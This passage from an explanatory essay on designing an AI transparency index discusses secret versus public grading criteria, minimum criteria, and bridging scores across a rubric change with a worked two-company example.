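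Undisclosed criteria could work as a defence only when grading public documents, because companies that write their own reports cannot answer questions they have not seen. Even with public documents, secret criteria would favour insiders, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out. Kevin Klyman, one of the 2025 researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. Because the criteria were public, his move gave Google no knowledge that its rivals lacked, but secret criteria would have put even a blameless researcher under suspicion. A company that loses points under a rule it never saw will also be reluctant to take part again.

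An index-maker can reasonably keep its choice of follow-up questions secret. It could state in the rubric that graders will ask for more detail on two of a company's answers, without saying which two. If the form-reading company reports error rates for Polish, Czech and German, the graders might ask how many German forms were in the test, which a company that ran the tests can answer in minutes.

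Dropping criteria that every company meets makes the scale more informative without changing the order of companies. If the Index dropped its four such criteria and rescaled the rest, xAI would go from 14 percent to about 10, and IBM would stay at 95. But companies may stop publishing what no longer earns points. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider even though the 2025 rubric still gave a point for it. Turning such a criterion into a minimum is therefore safer. A company would earn nothing for meeting it and lose a point for failing to. Companies have little reason to object, since they already meet it.

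### Scoring one year under both rubrics

Whichever criteria change, the index-maker needs a way to connect the old scores with the new ones. If an index switches rubrics between its first and second years, for example, the simplest way is to score one year's documents with both rubrics.

| Documents | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 42 |
| Year 2 | Not scored | 46 |

Someone who saw only the headline scores would report a fall from 60 to 46. That change has two parts:

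46 − 60 = (42 − 60) + (46 − 42) = −18 + 4

The documents were the same, so the 18-point drop comes from the new rubric. Scores rose 4 points between the years.

Each company needs its own pair of year 1 scores, one under each rubric, because subtracting the average drop of 18 from every old score can be misleading. Suppose there are only two companies. In year 1, the new rubric lowers Company A's score from 70 to 64 and Company B's from 50 to 20, so the averages are 60 and 42, as in the table. In year 2, A scores 66 and B scores 26, so both have improved. Subtracting 18 from the old scores would make A seem to have risen by 14 points, from 52 to 66, and B seem to have fallen by 6, from 32 to 26.

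Even the rise of 4 may overstate the companies' improvement. They wrote their first documents without knowing the new rubric and their second with it in front of them, so some of the gain could come from putting facts they had already published in the right place. Scoring the year 2 documents under the old rubric as well would help. If they scored 63, the companies would have improved on both measures, which is hard to achieve by rewording alone. If they scored 55, the companies would have dropped things that only the old rubric rewarded, and readers would want to know which. Comparing versions of a safety framework can reveal weakened promises in a similar way.

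Double scoring treats companies fairly and tells them where they stand, but it takes work. For the Transparency Index, a company would have had to answer up to 191 questions in the bridging year, 100 old ones and 91 that were new or altered. Companies already too busy to write one report would not do this. The team could have reduced the load by asking only a few volunteers for both sets of answers, or by rescoring old public documents under the new criteria, as Islam and Zaman did. The second method needs no cooperation from companies, but it would miss anything a company disclosed only because somebody asked.

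A team without the resources for any of this can still publish the new scores without a trend line and start a new series. The Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of health, schooling and income, was revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s, in many cases in response to academic criticism. Bommasani and colleagues note that these revisions complicate comparisons over time but that the index remains among the most trusted of its kind. A break in the series harms an index's credibility less than a headline about a 17-point fall that mostly reflects which companies the index graded.
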